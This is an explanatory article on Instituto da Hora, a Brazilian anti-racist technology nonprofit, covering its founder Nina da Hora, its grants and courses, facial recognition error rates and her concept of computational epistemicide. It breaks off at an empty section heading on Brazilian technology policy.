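# Instituto da Hora, a Brazilian institute for inclusive and anti-racist technology

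## The institute, its founder and its funding

Instituto da Hora is a Brazilian non-profit organisation that works against racism in digital technology. Nina da Hora, a computer scientist, founded it in 2020. The institute is based in the metropolitan area of Rio de Janeiro. It does research, runs courses for young people from poorer districts and tries to influence public policy. Brazilian and American foundations fund this work through time-limited grants.

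### Mission

The founding year and the clearest account of the institute's aims come from *Propostas selecionadas*, a list of technology-education projects published in October 2024 by Fundação Banco do Brasil, the foundation of the state-controlled bank Banco do Brasil. According to the list, the institute aims to "decentralise scientific knowledge", strengthen anti-racist narratives in technology and "emancipate digital rights in Brazil". The list describes its methods as data-focused research, work in networks and *incidência*, Brazilian civil society's term for advocacy. The wording is probably the institute's own, since entries in such lists usually begin as the applicant's text.

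Digital rights are human rights as they apply to digital technology, such as privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination. "Emancipating" them is an odd phrase in Portuguese too, but it probably means that people who have had little say over technology should be able to claim these rights for themselves.

Decentralising knowledge is easier to define, because the institute's choice of students shows what it means in practice. The project on the list is for young people from the *periferia*, the outlying and mostly poorer districts of Brazilian cities, in the north and northeast of the country. *Tecnologia é sobre pessoas* (Xavier, 2025) reports that another course, EncriptaDes, was for young people in Belém and Recife and encouraged Black, Indigenous, LGBTQIAP+ and quilombola people to take part. Quilombolas belong to communities descended from people who escaped slavery. Judging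 by these courses, "inclusive" technology concerns who gets to learn how digital systems work and who gets a job building them.

"Anti-racist" is a stricter standard than "inclusive", because a course could admit a very mixed group of students and still teach them to build the same systems as before. The mission statement applies "anti-racist" to narratives, which suggests that the institute also wants to change what people believe about who makes technology, whom it serves and whether it treats everyone alike.

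Other descriptions have a different emphasis. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Nina da Hora* describes the institute as a non-profit that promotes digital sovereignty and internet governance. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a country or community to decide about the data, software and infrastructure it depends on. Internet governance covers the rules and institutions that run the network. The institute may well work on both, but a description limited to them omits race, which is prominent in the mission statement and in the purposes of its largest known grants.

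Sources also disagree slightly about the address. Fundação Banco do Brasil places the institute in Duque de Caxias, in the Baixada Fluminense, the lowland region north of Rio, while Xavier places it in Rio de Janeiro. The cities are neighbours, so one source may give the registered address and the other the name of the larger city. Da Hora was born in Duque de Caxias, and an address there fits the institute's aim of moving scientific knowledge out of its usual centres.

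### Algorithmic racism

The institute was set up to work on what Brazilian researchers call algorithmic racism, in which automated systems produce or reinforce racial inequality through their data, their design or the way people use them.

In October 2023, Renata Souza, a Black member of Rio de Janeiro's state legislature, publicized an image generator's response to her request for a poster of a Black woman in a favela, in the style of an animated film. The software drew the woman holding a gun, although Souza's request did not mention a weapon.

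An image generator learns from a very large number of captioned pictures which visual elements tend to appear together. If many of the favela pictures come from news reports about shootings, the software learns a strong statistical link between "favela" and "gun" and adds a gun that the user didn't request. That is the likely explanation here, though only the developer could check it. The fault would then originate in the data, but design and use matter too. A developer can test for such links before release, but may not do so. A school or newspaper that uses the tool without checking the images closely will pass the stereotype on to people who never typed the request.

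*Racismo algorítmico e sociedade de plataformas*, by Machado and Ferreira Júnior, treats racism as structural, a historical pattern in social relations, and studies how automated systems reproduce and intensify it. On this view, the term applies even if nobody in this chain intended an insult. Some readers will feel that "racism" is too strong and prefer "bias" or "error", but on the structural view "error" is misleading because it suggests an isolated slip in a system that otherwise treats people equally. However, an unequal result alone does not show whether the data, the design or the use produced it, and each calls for a different remedy. Anyone who uses the term to demand a change still has to identify the cause in each case.

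In the interview *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*, the Brazilian researcher Tarcízio Silva discusses systems, from facial recognition to recommendation platforms, that deepen racial inequality while seeming technically neutral. The harm is harder to contest than a prejudiced official's decision because a score or ranking looks like a measurement. This is probably the best reason for an organisation like Instituto da Hora to spend effort on "narratives".

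Da Hora founded the institute in 2020, two years before Silva's book *Racismo Algorítmico*, one of Brazil's first critical overviews of algorithmic racism, came out. Brazilian researchers were therefore still working out the vocabulary for the subject when the institute began.

### Nina da Hora

Her full name is Ana Carolina Silva das Neves da Hora. She was born in 1995 and took her first degree in computer science at PUC-Rio, the Catholic university in Rio de Janeiro. *Nina Da Hora*, a profile from Stanford University's centre for the study of race and ethnicity (CCSRE), describes her at 25, close to when the institute was founded. She called herself a "scientist under construction" and an anti-racist hacker, and she researched fairness and ethics in AI. She came from a family of teachers and already had a YouTube channel and a podcast about science. The institute seems to continue that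 public teaching in a form that could receive grants and take on other people.

Her public work since then has dealt with much the same subjects. *Ana Carolina da Hora*, her entry in the archive of the Museu do Amanhã, a science museum in Rio, lists classes and lectures on artificial intelligence, digital security, privacy, algorithmic racism and "non-neutral technologies". In March 2022 she won the technology category of the Nise da Silveira prize, which Rio's secretariat for women awarded by popular vote.

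Nina da Hora did her master's research under Sandra Avila at Unicamp, a public university in the state of São Paulo. In A+ Alliance's directory profile, *Nina da Hora*, she describes the degree as being in ethics in computer vision, the branch of computing in which software interprets images. She set out to study biases in facial recognition and ways to reduce them. She has also published a book in Portuguese that explains algorithms to general readers.

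Da Hora's degree, book, lectures and prize help explain why the institute works on the subjects it does, but they are not evidence of what the institute has produced.

### Members and partners

Public documents connect one other person with the institute, Ray Baniwa, who belongs to the Baniwa, an Indigenous people of the north-western Amazon. NIC.br, the body that manages Brazil's .br internet addresses, lists him as a panel moderator from the non-profit sector and describes him as a communicator for Rede Wayuri, a member of Instituto da Hora, and a doctoral student in communication and culture at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. A collection from CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, gives the institute as his only affiliation. It includes him in a conversation about the environment and technology since the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, alongside people from universities,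 other non-profits and the internet industry.

His participation is better evidence of the institute's reach than another lecture by its founder would be, since it shows that somebody else represents the organisation in national debates, and on a subject some way from her own research. It is thin evidence about staffing. "Member" can mean an employee, an associate or a volunteer, and a man with two other roles may give the institute only part of his week. (Xavier is a doctoral student in the same university's communication and culture programme, so her account of the institute comes from fairly close by.)

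Partners give the institute some of the reach that a larger staff would. According to Xavier, it worked with Manas Digitais in Belém and Pajubá Tech in Recife on EncriptaDes. Both cities are far from Rio, and local groups can recruit students there without the institute opening its own offices.

### Grants

The institute's largest known sum of funding comes from the Ford Foundation, a private American foundation. Under the grant *For research, training and anti-racist engagement on the race and technology agenda*, the foundation approved $150,000 in September 2023 and a further $65,000 in January 2024, for work up to August 2025. A second grant, *For centering racial justice in the research and development of technology*, provides $100,000 from September 2025 to August 2027. The foundation lists both grants under "Institute of the Hour", a literal translation of the Portuguese name.

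The second grant began as soon as the first ended but is much smaller, averaging $50,000 a year compared with $107,500. The reason for the reduction is unclear from the outside. The foundation may have planned to taper its support, had less to give, or expected the institute to find other funders by then. Its decision to renew suggests that it was not badly disappointed with the institute.

The stated purpose also changed. The first grant was for research, training and engagement, which covers nearly everything the institute does. The second is for racial justice in the research and development of technology, and its title does not mention training. The Ford Foundation lists the new grant under topics including civil and human rights and government policy and practice, while the earlier grant's topics included civic participation. These changes suggest a shift away from teaching and towards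 how people make and govern technology, though a one-line purpose is weak evidence of what the money pays for.

Brazilian funding has gone to teaching. The project on Fundação Banco do Brasil's 2024 list, *Da Hora – Educação em Segurança da Informação*, has an approved value of R$250,000. It teaches young people the theory and practice of managing and protecting information and data, partly so they can work in the technology sector. Two of the four projects on the list share this value, the lowest, and the other two received R$423,000 and R$475,152. Fundo Baobá, a Brazilian fund for racial equity, supported EncriptaDes, though Xavier gives no amount.

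The institute's budget cannot be inferred from this information, but the terms of the grants show which work is likely to be hardest to fund. A grant for a course covers teachers, materials and perhaps some administration. It does not normally pay someone to spend three months reading a draft law, or support a research project between funders. Broad grants can cover such work, but the institute's one known broad funder now gives less than half as much per year as it did before. Exchange rates add uncertainty, since the Ford grants are in dollars and an organisation in Rio pays most of its bills in reais.

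None of these funders is a technology company, so the institute can criticise such companies without risking the goodwill of a firm that pays for its courses. Banco do Brasil's ties to the state could raise a similar worry about criticism of government, but a course on information security has little to do with the decisions the institute would want to contest. Timing is the more ordinary risk, because the current Ford grant ends in August 2027 and a small organisation has to start looking for the next one well before that, usually with the same people who do the research and teaching.

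## Training courses and teaching about technology

Da Hora taught computing for several years before she founded the institute. In 2016, according to Museu do Amanhã, she coordinated a project of PyLadies, an international network that encourages women to program in Python. She later started her own YouTube channel and podcast. The institute's courses have similar aims, but they take selected groups of students and involve local partners.

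### The YouTube channel and the podcast

Museu do Amanhã calls the channel Computação da Hora, a pun on her surname, since *da hora* is also Brazilian slang for "cool". Instituto Serrapilheira, a private Brazilian institute that supports science and science communication, calls it Computação sem Caô, or "no-nonsense computing".

According to Serrapilheira, it began when da Hora set out to explain algorithms to her grandmother. She compared an algorithm to a cake recipe: a computer follows instructions in a certain order to turn data into a result, much as a cook follows steps to turn ingredients into a cake. The comparison needs no mathematics and shows beginners that somebody wrote the instructions and could have written them differently.

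The cake recipe comparison works less well for the systems that raise most of the worries about algorithmic racism. An automatic procedure adjusts an image generator's numerical settings to fit the training pictures, so nobody writes the important steps by hand. When the software drew Renata Souza's favela woman with a gun, probably nobody had written an instruction to add one. A teacher can start with the cake recipe but has to explain much more to account for that picture.

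The podcast, Ogunhê, is about Black scientists. Its name is a greeting to Ogum, the deity of iron and tools in Afro-Brazilian religions. In *Ogunhe Podcast*, a talk for an online congress of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, Da Hora said the podcast was meant to recover these scientists' history and make their work visible, so that Black people feel more represented. She also wanted to show how their achievements had helped society. People in 22 countries had listened to it on Spotify, a wide spread for a podcast in Portuguese, although a country is counted even if it has only one listener.

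The institute seems to have kept the purpose of this earlier work more than its format. Ogunhê is an early example of the "anti-racist narratives" in the institute's mission statement, and PyLadies, like the institute's later courses, was for people underrepresented in computing. Serrapilheira lists greater gender and racial diversity among the channel's main aims. Courses reach fewer people than videos, but students can ask questions, whereas a video's maker rarely learns whether viewers understood.

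### How da Hora explains algorithms

Da Hora's own teaching has moved on from the cake recipe. In *Comunicação, Ciência e Política na internet* (Da Hora, 2024), the text of her closing talk at a meeting of Brazilian science communicators, she objected to treating an algorithm as a person. She noticed that colleagues referred to it with a pronoun, and then caught herself calling it *ele* ("he"). In her view, people who talk this way start to believe that an algorithm can have experiences and make decisions, and they forget about the companies and developers who built it.

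The pronoun is weak evidence, because Portuguese has no separate word for "it" and *ele* is the usual pronoun for any masculine noun. Her point about responsibility doesn't depend on the grammar, though. A student who thinks "this company's software rejected me" instead of "the algorithm rejected me" has someone to complain to.

She is wary of the word "learning" for similar reasons. She says machines learn "by exhaustion" from enormous quantities of data, whereas people learn a great deal in pauses, from experience and in conversations at the bar. She thinks using the same word for both makes the technology seem more marvellous than it is. She may be right, but "machine learning" is the standard name of the field, and students who want a job in it will have to use the term, so it is probably better to teach the word along with her warning.

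Da Hora's most useful example for young people may be the phone app that makes a user look older or like a baby. She described such apps as a way for developers to collect pictures of faces from many countries and train algorithms on them. Students may have used one for fun, and the example raises the question of what happened to their photos afterwards.

Some of Da Hora's colleagues objected to teaching on social media because the platforms collect users' data and may help to spread disinformation. She defended it as harm reduction, by which she meant working with the tools available. Newspapers often charge for access, and schools and universities reach only part of the public, so a science communicator who stays off the platforms misses much of the potential audience. She also demanded that platforms answer for how they collect, organise and distribute information.

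The argument is persuasive about reach but weaker on dependence, because a company that ranks videos can decide, without explanation, to show a teacher's work to fewer people. Da Hora has also sat on TikTok's safety council in Brazil, which may give her some influence over one platform but ties her to a company she might need to criticise. Courses with local partners avoid part of this problem, since a community group can find students without a ranking system.

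She also wants Brazilians to look less to the United States for models. Her example in the talk was Ghana NLP, a project in which computer scientists, linguists and volunteers build software to translate English into languages such as Twi and Yoruba. She presented it as a way to recover languages that colonisers had tried to erase. "Recover" is too strong for Twi and Yoruba, which have millions of speakers, but plenty of software still serves those speakers badly. Lessons on algorithmic racism can easily become a long list of harms, so an example of people building something for themselves is useful in a classroom.

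### EncriptaDes

EncriptaDes, a course for young people from the outskirts of Belém and Recife, is the best-documented of the institute's own teaching projects. Xavier does not say how the institute shared the work with its local partners, Manas Digitais and Pajubá Tech, or what Fundo Baobá's support paid for. The partners' names suggest whom each could reach. *Mana* is a familiar word for "sister". *Pajubá* is a slang full of Yoruba words that Brazilian *travestis* (a trans feminine identity) and other LGBTQ people have used, partly to keep outsiders, including the police, from understanding them. The name suits a partner on this course because *encriptar* means "to encrypt".

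Going by the title, encryption was probably one of the subjects. Encryption turns readable information into a form that only someone with the right key can turn back. In a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, it works roughly like this:

1. Each phone creates a pair of linked keys, which are very long numbers. It shares the public key and keeps the private key to itself.
2. The sender's phone combines its own private key with the recipient's public key to calculate a secret number. The recipient's phone can calculate the same number from the opposite pair.
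3. The sender's phone uses this number to scramble the message.
4. The company's servers pass on the scrambled text, which the company cannot read.
5. The recipient's phone uses the shared number to unscramble it.

The app does all this automatically, so a beginner can leave the mathematics for later and start with simpler practical skills. A user has to know which apps encrypt messages in this way, how to compare security codes with a friend to check that nobody is impersonating them, and whether the app also encrypts its backups. The user also needs a good screen lock, because encrypting messages between two phones doesn't protect them if somebody picks up one of the phones unlocked.

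Such skills could matter a lot to the people the institute encouraged to apply. A gay teenager may not want relatives to read certain messages, and a quilombola activist in a land dispute may have good reason to keep a contact list private. The skills give people some control over what others can find out about them, a part of digital rights they can exercise without waiting for a company or a court. They do not remove racism from software.

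### Xavier's interviews with participants

Xavier studied EncriptaDes together with the introductory course of PretaLab, another Rio de Janeiro initiative, which teaches cis and trans Black and Indigenous women. She presented the work, which comes from her master's dissertation, at a Brazilian communication congress in 2025.

She used semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher prepares questions but can follow up on whatever the interviewee brings up. She then applied thematic analysis, a method that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out in 2006. The researcher reads the interviews closely, labels relevant passages, groups related labels into themes and checks the themes against the interviews. The method suits a study of what a course meant to people, but it depends a good deal on the researcher's judgement, and another reader might group the same passages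 differently.

Xavier's two main themes were education as a means of social change in the participants' lives and *aquilombamento moderno*, roughly "modern quilombo-making". Black Brazilians now use *quilombo* both for the historical communities and for gathering to protect and support one another. The Black women Xavier interviewed saw themselves as part of a community where they felt stronger, welcome, understood and seen.

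This second theme is more interesting because it suggests that a course can offer something a video channel mostly can't. The women also described racism and sexism in their daily lives and in technology, and Xavier found that people in the field often deny that racism exists. She interprets this through the psychologist Maria Aparecida Bento's idea of a "narcissistic pact", an unspoken agreement among white people to avoid the subject and so keep their privileges. A woman who meets that denial at work may benefit more from a few people who believe her than from more programming practice. It would take later interviews to find out whether the network lasts after the classes end.

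The study is much weaker evidence about the institute in particular. Xavier reports the themes for both courses together, and PretaLab accepts only women, which could explain some of the sense of community. She describes her interviewees as Black women, while EncriptaDes recruited young people more generally, so her findings may not hold for the young men on the course or for Indigenous participants. Her short conference paper does not give the number of interviewees or quote them, so readers cannot check how strong the themes were.

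The interviews also cannot show whether the courses improved anyone's skills or chances of getting a job. People who sign up for a technology course are often already looking for a way into the field, and some would have found another. A researcher would need to compare participants with a similar group who did not attend, or at least test participants before and after the classes and phone them a year later. The tests and calls would be fairly cheap to add to a future course, though they would take time from a small organisation.

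Xavier also concludes that the two initiatives contribute to the debate about racism in technology because they put Black women in leading roles. This is plausible, but the interviews support only the claim that the women felt stronger. The wider claim needs evidence from outside the classroom that participants or others spoke up and that people listened.

### Information security and later teaching

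The institute's project on Fundação Banco do Brasil's 2024 list, Da Hora – Educação em Segurança da Informação, seems closely related to EncriptaDes. Both projects concern the protection of information, and the newer one covers the north and northeast of Brazil, where Belém and Recife are located. It could be a continuation, but the projects have different funders and names, so it is safer to count them separately.

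Instituto da Hora was the only organisation on the list to make information security its main subject, while the others chose broader subjects. Casa de Cultura, Esporte e Cidadania Dona Joana, in the state of Bahia, planned a technical course in information technology, a language course and preparation for university entrance exams. Instituto Oportunidade Brasil proposed IT training and job preparation for young Black people, and UX para Minas Pretas works on Black women's careers in technology.

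A clear advantage of that choice is that students can apply what they learn to their own phones even if they never work in technology. It is less certain to lead to a job, because many security jobs require a knowledge of networks and operating systems that takes a long time to build up. For most beginners, a course like this is likely to be a first step. The project's stated aims include both all-round education and entry into the technology sector, and it could easily achieve one without the other. The list records an approved plan and does not show whether the course was completed.

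The Ford Foundation's first grant also covered training. Other teaching is da Hora's own work, including her book on algorithms. B9's *the shift diversidade e tecnologia*, the page for a podcast episode about diversity in technology, mentions her digital literacy projects for young people from poor outskirts and state schools. Digital literacy is the ability to use digital technology, understand how it works and judge its effects. The institute recruits similar students, but B9 does not link the projects to the institute.

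In 2025 a group of secondary-school students invited da Hora onto their own podcast. In the script, Mundaréu's *Roteiro episodio 2 Algoritmos* (2025), the presenters explain that an algorithm is a step-by-step sequence for carrying out a function, much like a cake recipe. They set the explanation to music influenced by hip hop and funk, with a sound effect from the Star Wars robot R2-D2. They give this definition before introducing da Hora, so they may well have learned it elsewhere.

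## Research on computer vision and the erasure of knowledge

Da Hora's master's research at Unicamp began with ways to reduce bias in facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces and reports likely matches. In later essays, she argues that less biased software would not be enough, because automated systems can also erase people's ways of knowing. The work is her own, some of it done with university colleagues, and the institute appears mainly as an affiliation.

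### How facial recognition works

Phones use verification, which checks whether two faces belong to the same person. A camera in a railway station needs identification, which compares each passer-by's face with a list of stored faces.

In both cases, the software first detects a face in the picture and turns it to a standard position. According to *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), poor lighting can leave dark-skinned faces underexposed, and a badly adjusted camera photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Both problems make the software more likely to miss a true match.

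A neural network then turns the face into a long list of numbers, called a template. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how developers train such a network on pairs of photos. Training adjusts the network's settings to raise the similarity score when two photos show the same person and lower it when they show different people. Many of the photos come from the internet, and some large collections consist of photos of celebrities. If the collection includes few people from some group, the network gets little training in telling them apart, and strangers from that group can have similar templates.

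Next, the software compares the new template with every template on the stored list and scores each pair. The people who draw up the list also affect the errors, because each face they add is another chance of a false match, in which the system wrongly reports that two images show the same person. People are most likely to resemble each other by chance when they are of the same sex, age and origin. A list of mostly young Black men therefore puts other young Black men at more risk of a false match than anyone else who walks past.

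Finally, the software reports any pair whose score reaches a threshold. In *Face Recognition*, the NIST researcher Patrick Grother (2026) explains that the system's owner sets this threshold as a matter of policy. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more people who are on the list. The same threshold can be strict for one group and lax for another, because pairs of strangers tend to score higher in some groups than in others.

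Instead of using a threshold, investigators can ask for a set number of the closest faces, such as eight. The software then returns eight people even if the right person isn't on the list, and the identification depends on whoever reviews them. Grother stresses that people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the software tends to fail on difficult cases, where a human reviewer may be unable to correct it.

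### An invented example

In an invented example, a camera scans 100,000 passers-by, 20 of whom are on a list of wanted people. The system finds 18 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags about 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. Only about 15% of the 118 alerts that officers receive are correct. Most alerts are wrong even though the system handles 99.9% of innocent passers-by correctly, because there are so many more innocent people than wanted ones.

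The crowd can then be split into two equal groups with the same number of wanted people but different false match rates.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Wanted people found | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| False match rate | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| False alerts (approximate) | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 26% | 11% | 15% |

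The system finds wanted people equally well in both groups, so a test that counted only successes would show no difference. But it produces three times as many false alerts about innocent people in group B. An officer who gives every alert the same weight will trust the alerts about group B far too much.

### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

The best-known figures on race and face software come from *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. *Gender Shades* tested gender classification, in which software guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reports error rates of 34.7% for Black women and 0.8% for white men, but it makes the common mistake of describing the errors as failures to identify people. Gender classification doesn't compare a face with a stored list of faces, so the study gives no estimate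 of anyone's risk of a false match. Software can mistake a woman for a man and still match her correctly to her passport photo. The study was important because it showed how badly a commercial product could work for one group while working almost perfectly for another.

NIST measures that risk directly. In a bulletin about its 2019 report, it said that for many algorithms, but not all, groups differed much more in false matches than in missed ones. Grother's June 2026 presentation includes newer figures. At one fixed threshold, and with only men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons. For two men born in Ghana, it did so about once in 1,550, or some 15 times as often.

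These rates are for single pairs of photos, whereas the rates in the invented example are for a search of the whole list. If each comparison is independent, a man compared with 100 others like him would have about a 6% chance of at least one false match if he was born in Ghana, and about 0.4% if he was born in Poland. Real lists are more mixed and owners of large systems usually choose stricter thresholds, so the gap between these percentages matters more than their size. Grother also gives an example from actual database searches, in which about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women produced a false match, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

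These numbers are not a reliable estimate of the risk in Brazil. NIST groups people by region of birth, and a Black Brazilian may not closely resemble either the Ghanaian or the Polish men. The pairwise tests also use good portrait photos. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the differences may be larger with poor images from street cameras, where they are also harder to measure.

### Computational epistemicide

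Epistemicide is the destruction or disqualification of a people's ways of knowing. Da Hora takes the term from the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos and, more importantly for her, from the Brazilian thinkers Sueli Carneiro and Angela Figueiredo, who connected it with racism. Carneiro used it for the systematic denial of knowledge that Black people produce. Da Hora uses her own term, computational epistemicide, for the erasure of ways of knowing through the design of automated systems.

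She sets it out most fully in "Contra a métrica do mundo" ("Against the metric of the world"), an essay based on her master's research and published in *Futuros possíveis* (2025), a special AI issue of the magazine SSIR Brasil. In the essay, she attacks banks that profit from refusing credit to Black customers, although Fundação Itaú, the foundation of one of Brazil's largest banks, sponsored the issue.

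Da Hora's argument begins with the history of statistics. Francis Galton developed regression and correlation while trying to rank human beings, and he, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher all supported eugenics, the movement to "improve" populations by controlling who had children. She believes people still think this way when they define a normal population and treat everyone else as a deviation. The history is accurate, but a method's origin doesn't determine what it does today. NIST uses the same kind of statistics to show that facial recognition produces more false matches for some demographic groups than for others.

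Her point about time is stronger. Machine learning relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, and its predictions can help make that true. If a lender's software rejects a young Black man's application for a student loan, he has less chance of escaping poverty, and his later poverty seems to confirm that he was a bad risk.

Da Hora divides computational epistemicide into four layers. One layer, data collection and ontology, concerns what developers record and which categories they use. Her example is police records, which describe police work as much as crime because officers decide where to patrol, whom to stop and whom to let off with a warning. Software trained on these records predicts where the police are likely to act, and more patrols in those places then produce more records.

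At the layer of modelling and representation, developers turn a person into a vector, or list of numbers. A credit model's list may include formal schooling, postcode and credit history but not membership of a mutual-aid network. If a woman has paid into a neighbourhood savings group every month for ten years, her neighbours know that she is reliable, but the lender's software has no way to record it. Da Hora calls turning a person into a vector an act of violence. That is hard to accept as a general rule, since a hospital also turns a patient into numbers when it records her blood pressure, but the savings group shows that the process can leave out what a community knows about a person.

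Metrics and optimisation is the most mathematical layer. In the standard formulation, which da Hora gives in words and symbols, a developer has examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where x describes a case and y is the recorded answer. The developer also chooses a set H of possible models and a loss function L, which puts a number on each mistake. Training looks for the model h in H that makes the average loss as small as possible:

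(1/n) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

A model's average accuracy can hide its errors on a small group. With 950 examples from one group and 50 from another, a model that is right about everyone in the larger group and wrong about everyone in the smaller one is 95% accurate. Accuracy can also mislead when the recorded answers are unfair. Da Hora writes of a "fetishism of accuracy", giving the example of software that predicts reoffending with 95% accuracy. It is trained on records of whom the police caught and the courts convicted, so in her view it mostly reproduces old patterns of policing. She treats the 95% too literally as a measure of how faithfully the software copies those patterns, but she is right that a score measured against unfair records cannot reveal that the records are unfair.

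The layer of governance and infrastructure covers who stores the data, who can use it and who makes money from it. When a government leaves decisions about benefits to a company's proprietary software, a person who loses a benefit may be unable to examine or challenge the decision. Data protection laws often rely on consent, which da Hora considers close to meaningless when refusing means losing an essential service.

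She doubts the usual remedies for similar reasons. More representative data would still come from the same institutions and use the same categories. Technical measures of fairness often conflict. For example, if one group has more recorded loan defaults than another, an imperfect score that indicates the same risk in both groups will generally have different error rates for each. Transparency can make a bad rule easier to defend. A bank may explain that it uses postcodes to predict risk, but the explanation doesn't change the segregation that made postcodes predictive.

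Da Hora therefore wants people to have a right "not to be computed", and she wants some decisions about freedom and opportunity to be made without algorithms. She doesn't oppose computing itself, and in the SSIR Brasil essay she also proposes systems accountable to the communities they affect, and community control of data. She describes these proposals only briefly and doesn't explain who would speak for a community or what should happen when its members disagree.

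### Training, operational and platform images

The later essay, *Imagens que a máquina lê, mundos que ela apaga* (da Hora, 2026), applies the concept to computer vision. It appeared in the design journal *Arcos Design* and lists Unicamp's Institute of Computing and Instituto da Hora as the author's affiliations. This affiliation is the clearest link between the concept and the institute, but it doesn't show that the institute funded the research or that its other members took part.

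Da Hora follows an image from the scene to the camera's sensor, then to pixels, to features such as edges and textures, to a compressed list of numbers and finally to a decision. Each step discards information that makes no difference to the system's objective. She uses the term computational epistemicide for cases where these losses fall repeatedly on the same people, places and experiences. In her view, the problem includes both false matches and faces that never count as recognisable in the first place.

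She distinguishes three kinds of image by what people and systems do with them. Training images are the examples a model learns from. Developers take them from institutions, surveillance systems and the internet, then crop, label and discard them. Small decisions at this stage determine whose face counts as typical and whose as "difficult". The image generator that put a gun in Renata Souza's picture was probably trained on a collection shaped by such decisions.

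Operational images trigger an action, and a person may never see them. The term comes from the German filmmaker Harun Farocki, who studied the images that guide missiles and monitor production lines. Da Hora extends it to images from cameras that trigger alarms, direct patrols or pick out a traveller at a border. The station camera in the invented example produces such images, and the 75 innocent people in group B would probably never see the picture that got them into trouble.

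Platform images are the selfies, memes and videos that people post on social media. Companies' software classifies and ranks them before other users see them. A platform may show footage of police violence to fewer people in the name of users' well-being, or apply a nudity filter more strictly to Black bodies. Da Hora refers to critical studies of platforms to support the point about nudity filters but gives no rates, so how common this is remains unclear from the essay.

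She contrasts all three with social uses of images as evidence, memory and counter-narrative. The essay gives little detail on these uses, but a phone video of police beating someone illustrates them. A lawyer can use it as evidence, a family can keep it to remember someone, and neighbours can show it to contradict an official account. The same video may also become a platform image when someone posts it, a training image when a company collects it, and an operational image if police run the bystanders' faces through a database. The categories are therefore more useful for following one image through several uses than for sorting images into separate groups.

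### Anthropology and the ethics of facial recognition

*Recognition under suspicion* (Marini, da Hora and Avila, 2025) takes a different approach to facial recognition. Avila, da Hora's supervisor, works in computer science, and Marisol Marini contributes anthropology. The article appeared in *GIS*, an anthropology journal of the University of São Paulo. According to her author note, da Hora founded the institute with Black and Indigenous activists and researchers, but the article is the three authors' academic work.

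The research examines facial recognition from within, as a way of producing knowledge, and draws on actor-network theory. This approach, associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, traces how people and things produce a result together. A researcher using it to study a false match would look at the camera's position, the training photos, the threshold, the stored list and the officer who trusted the alert. Blaming only the algorithm or only the officer would leave out most of these factors.

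Marini and colleagues object to an ethics that considers only a technology's direct and visible effects. For example, a developer could pass an ethics review that looked only at wrongful stops, even if it had made the much less visible decision three years earlier to collect photos without asking the people in them. They also argue that people consciously limit the role of ethics in developing algorithms, so the researchers want to question what counts as ethical practice as well as whether developers follow it.

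This is a good case for putting anthropologists and computer scientists on the same project. In practice, though, if responsibility is spread across a long chain of people and objects, each company or official can blame somebody else. Because a network can't pay compensation, Da Hora's own warning against talking about algorithms as if they were people is a useful correction.

### What the concept adds to "bias"

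The Federation of American Scientists considers a facial recognition system biased against a group if it makes more errors on that group than on the general population. This definition works because there is a correct answer to whether two photos show the same person, and it also gives engineers a clear target.

Computational epistemicide concerns decisions made before anyone measures errors, such as what to record, what to predict and whose judgement of success to accept. The concept is most useful where the correct answer is disputed. Whether someone is "creditworthy", for example, depends on what a lender accepts as proof, and a model could have the same error rate for every demographic group while ignoring participation in savings groups. In facial recognition, the concept is less useful for analysing the matching than for examining the choices around it, including who goes on the watchlist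 and where the cameras are placed.

Carneiro's concept of epistemicide concerns knowledge, but da Hora stretches it a long way, to include memories, bodies and ways of existing. The word could then cover both an unrecognised face and a discredited healing tradition, which are different harms. A woman whose face the software fails to recognise has lost access to something, perhaps a bank account, but nobody has necessarily lost any knowledge.

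Parts of the theory could be tested. A lender could add records from neighbourhood savings groups to its credit model and see whether it approved more people who repaid their loans. If so, the old model had been discarding useful knowledge. Testing whether the model helped to destroy this knowledge would take years, because researchers would have to track whether savings groups declined as members came to depend on formal credit scores. Da Hora might reply that such a test still lets the lender decide what the knowledge is worth. That is a fair objection, but it concerns values, as does the claim that a vector is a form of violence, and experiments can't settle either.

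Her strongest claim is harder to test. In the SSIR Brasil essay, she calls computational epistemicide a fundamental characteristic of machine learning in structurally unequal societies, not a correctable defect. Read literally, this would count against Ghana NLP, which she praised in 2024 for building language software for Twi and Yoruba. She also writes in the essay that people can rewrite code and design systems differently. The more defensible version is probably that machine learning tends to erase knowledge when the people who hold it have no say in the design. That version allows for exceptions, which researchers could look for.

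Better accuracy would answer part of her criticism. If a new algorithm cut false matches by 90% in both groups in the invented example, officers would receive about 10 false alerts instead of 100, and 18 of 28 alerts, or 64%, would be correct. That would spare about 90 innocent people, a large benefit whatever one thinks of the theory. Three-quarters of the false alerts would still involve people in Group B. In practice, the improvement might not be equal across groups, and in its 2019 bulletin NIST expected the most accurate algorithms to have smaller differences between them. The Federation of American Scientists finds that accuracy has risen a great deal since then, but the differences remain.

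A facial recognition system with equal error rates for everyone can still treat people unequally, depending on where the cameras are. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for shoplifters mainly in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even with equal error rates, most false alerts would have gone to those shops. Retraining the model would not fix this, and da Hora's case for refusal is mainly about whether the cameras should be there at all.

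## Facial recognition and technology policy in Brazil

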